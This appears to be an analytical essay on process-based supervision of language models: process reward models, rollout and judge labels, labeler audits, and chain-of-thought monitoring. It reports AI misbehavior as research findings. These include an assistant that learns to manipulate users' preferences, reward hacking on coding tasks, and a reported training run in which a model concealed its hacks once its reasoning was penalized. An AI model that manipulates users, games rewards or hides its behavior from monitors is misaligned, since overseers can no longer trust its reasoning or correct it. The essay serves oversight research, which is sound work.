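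Ought gives two reasons to prefer process-based systems. First, some important questions, such as the long-term effects of a policy, offer no outcomes to train on. Second, training on outcomes means training on a measurement of them. If a capable system can raise the measurement more easily by corrupting sensors or institutions than by doing the task, training will eventually favor the corruption.

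Uesato and colleagues illustrate the second reason with an assistant that is trained on users' overall satisfaction and may learn to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't add to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant could still influence people, but training wouldn't select for it. Penalizing manipulation when someone notices it is a weaker remedy, because it leaves unnoticed manipulation in place.

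Lightman and colleagues note that safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax, and that developers under pressure may reject these methods as a result. Their PRM chose more correct answers than their ORM, so they call the tax negative, at least in mathematics.

This argument requires that someone judge each step on its merits and that the reward for a step not depend on what happens afterward. Reinforcement learning can violate the second condition even when the labels are perfect. Uesato and colleagues satisfied this condition by treating every step as a separate episode, in which the policy wrote 96 candidate steps and the PRM picked one. Most later methods add the outcome reward, or the scores of later steps, to a step's return. A step then gets a higher return if it leads to text that scores well, which is the kind of incentive that process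 supervision was supposed to remove.

### Rollout labels judge in hindsight

Rollout labels don't meet the first condition. Ought describes two ways to train an adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based one learns to make decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. A rollout label is a judgment in hindsight because it records outcomes.

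Uesato and colleagues make a similar distinction for human raters, who can evaluate a step directly or judge it by the outcomes it leads to. Feedback on every step can therefore still be outcome-based, as rollout labels are. These labels help with credit assignment, but they don't add a human view of what counts as good reasoning.

The instructions for the 2022 annotators defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that has to be undone before the correct solution can be reached. Rollouts don't test for the first kind of mistake, and they test for the second badly, because a rollout that repairs the mistake still counts as a success. Rollouts also require a known answer, so they can't be used on the questions behind Ought's first reason, which don't have one.

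In mathematics this may matter less than it sounds. Uesato and colleagues expect outcomes and sound reasoning to go together more closely there than elsewhere. One of their results supports this. They trained a policy that had seen only five worked solutions, first by checking final answers and then with an ORM's scores. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step was 12.4% with answer checks and 5.5% with the ORM, although nobody had labeled a step for either. (The ranges, 2.1% to 22.8% and 2.6% to 8.4%, overlap.)

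That reassurance doesn't apply to tasks where bad behavior improves the result. If a completer continues a customer-service conversation eight times from a flattering lie, and seven of the continuations end with a satisfied customer, the lie gets a soft label of 0.875.

### Whose standard a judge applies

A judge model reads the step itself, so it can label steps by a standard of correctness that people write. VersaPRM, for example, instructed its judge to mark steps as bad if they were too hard to verify. But the judge decides how the instructions apply to each step, and a mistake it can't recognize goes into the training data labeled as sound reasoning.

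Ought's argument does allow a component to be built and understood by a delegate other than a person, provided that people understand how the delegate behaves. By this test, judge labels preserve oversight only to the extent that people have good evidence about how the judge behaves. A judge's agreement rate on grade-school problems is poor evidence of how it behaves on Olympiad problems, where judges miss far more errors.

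Human labels are imperfect too. Lightman and colleagues showed the PRM800K labelers the final answer because it can help labelers clear up their own misunderstandings, and Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution. A tired annotator in either project could have relied on the answer instead of checking each step. But annotators could also reject a step even when the final answer was right, which a rollout can't do.

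### Catching flawed steps behind right answers

Solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step are the best test of oversight, because checking only the final answer misses all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which each PRM located the error, with the number of solutions in parentheses. The first three PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

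| PRM | Source of labels | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's PRM on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 0.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen team's PRM on PRM800K | People | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and a judge, where they agree | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | Rollouts | 14.3 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
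| Skywork-PRM-7B | – | 57.1 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 27.8 |

The averages weight the four sets equally, but GSM8K has only seven solutions, so a single one moves a PRM's average by 3.6 points. Much of the 27.8 average for Skywork's PRM comes from finding four of the seven GSM8K errors. Over all 521 solutions, it found about 17% of the errors, while the first three PRMs found about 4%, 33% and 56%, so the order of those three doesn't depend on the GSM8K sample.

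A difference in strictness explains part of the gap. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 94% to 97% of the sound solutions in each set, and it would have caught more errors with a stricter threshold. The filtered PRM passed as few as 83%, a modest loss given how many more errors it found.

If a PRM is following the outcome, it should miss more errors when the final answer is right than when it is wrong. The next table helps to show whether this happens, using the same study's figures averaged over the three harder sets.

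| PRM | First errors found in all flawed solutions (%) | In flawed solutions with right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's PRM on Math-Shepherd data | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen team's PRM on PRM800K | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | 15.7 | 13.7 |

A correct final answer hardly changed how often the PRMs trained on human labels and on filtered labels detected errors. It halved the detection rate of the PRM that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd data, as one would expect if that PRM had learned to judge steps by the final answer. But Math-Shepherd's own PRM, which learned from the same kind of labels with a different base model, shows only a small drop, so the labels don't always produce this bias. The more consistent problem is that these two PRMs miss most errors on hard problems, whether or not the final answer is right.

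The filtered PRM is the strongest evidence for automatic labels. It had no hand-marked training solutions and still beat the PRM trained on human labels, but it also had far more training data. The comparison depended on human judgment, because it relied on the errors that experts had marked in ProcessBench.

### Auditing the labels and anchoring them to human marks

Defenders of automatic labeling can argue that oversight doesn't require a person to mark every step, because people can check a sample and tie the labeler to a smaller set of human marks. Yang and colleagues take a similar view in their survey of training with less human supervision, which lists independent audits among the ways human intent still enters, along with objectives, initial data and safety constraints. They also warn that feedback becomes more prone to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent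 evidence, which is a good reason to have people do some of the auditing.

OpenAI's checks on its human labelers would be easy to apply to models. In each round of labeling, the researchers set aside 10 to 20 problems, marked which steps a labeler could reasonably call incorrect, and mixed these problems at random into the labelers' work. They removed labelers whose quality dropped too far. A team could give a judge or completer the same kind of control problems and repeat the test whenever the judge, the policy or the subject changes.

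The choice of control problems matters more than their number. At ProcessBench's rates, three or four of every 100 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers would be flawed, compared with about 52 of every 100 for Omni-MATH. Hard problems take more expertise to check, but an audit of easy ones could show excellent agreement without testing the labeler on the errors that matter. An audit that counts all steps equally has the same weakness, because most steps are sound.

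Sampling also works better for common mistakes than for rare ones. Suppose a labeler approves a particular invalid argument that occurs in one solution per thousand. A dataset of 1.5 million solutions would contain about 1,500 examples, but a random audit of 300 solutions would have only a 26% chance of including any, and even then the auditor might overlook the mistake. Reinforcement learning may make the argument more common, because the policy gets rewarded for using it.

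A PRM's scores can help people decide which solutions to check. When the best answer-selection system of Uesato and colleagues could decline to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A team could send those questions to human reviewers. Because this selects only low-scoring solutions, auditors should also read some high-scoring ones.

Anchoring automatic labels to human judgment has some experimental support. In small-scale experiments by Lightman and colleagues, some reward models learned from whole-solution verdicts by a large PRM, which had itself been trained on human labels. These models chose right answers more often than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the large PRM's better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.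 If so, the large PRM passed on some of the human standard to the models trained on its verdicts. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured whether final answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound.

The quality of a labeler checked against human labels is also limited by those labels. Few of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer, and all of them concern mathematics. A labeler checked against it could be excellent at finding the mistakes behind wrong answers but have received little correction on the cases where oversight is most needed, such as flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer.

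### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Even perfect labels apply only to what the model writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written solution needn't reflect the model's reasoning, most of which takes place inside the neural network, and they consider this especially important where a model might deceive. Ought had in mind systems made of separate parts, each with a job that people understand, where the steps are the actual process. A language model's written step is an output, and training strengthens whatever produces outputs that score well.

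This matters because people also use written reasoning to watch for misbehavior. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. They found that this can catch reward hacking far better than watching only actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call such monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

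*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes an accidental test in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

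These percentages measure different things, but they can be combined. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as their telltale features, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about each hack it mentioned, rather than leaving hacks out entirely. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

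In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The size of the effect may differ for other models, because hiding a shortcut presumably takes some control over the written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's do.

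### Why scoring steps for correctness is different

Google's penalty applied to reasoning that accurately described bad behavior, so a model could avoid it by omitting the description and still earn the reward for the shortcut. A PRM that judges correctness penalizes false or invalid steps, and the policy can avoid the penalty by writing valid ones. If the policy deletes a step that the argument needs, a good PRM or a careful reader can notice the gap. Rewarding correct steps therefore doesn't conflict with readable reasoning in the way that penalizing admissions of bad behavior does.

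The two cases are still related. The policy that wrote "2 days in a day" could drop the phrase, keep 6 × 2 = 12 and get full marks. The written solution would improve, but a reader would lose the only sign that the model had misunderstood something. Rahman and colleagues' policies learned to put a whole solution into one step, which shows that training can change how reasoning is presented without improving it.

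The risk probably depends on which text the PRM scores. Many models now reason at length before they write a solution for the reader. Scoring only that solution is much like grading an essay, and it leaves the earlier reasoning unscored. Scoring the earlier reasoning is closer to what happened at Google. A PRM that detects the first error would penalize a policy for writing "481 is prime", even if the next sentence corrects it. The policy might learn to check the factors first, or it might learn not to write down tentative thoughts.

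Leaving the earlier reasoning unscored would protect it for monitoring, although training on the solution could still influence it indirectly. It would also give up step-level credit for the text where the model does most of its problem solving. It is unclear how much step scores harm monitoring, because the reinforcement learning experiments with PRMs have mainly tracked accuracy, rewards and length. A team could measure the harm by training two copies of a policy, only one of them with step scores on its reasoning, then giving both some problems with a tempting shortcut and comparing how often each takes it without saying so.
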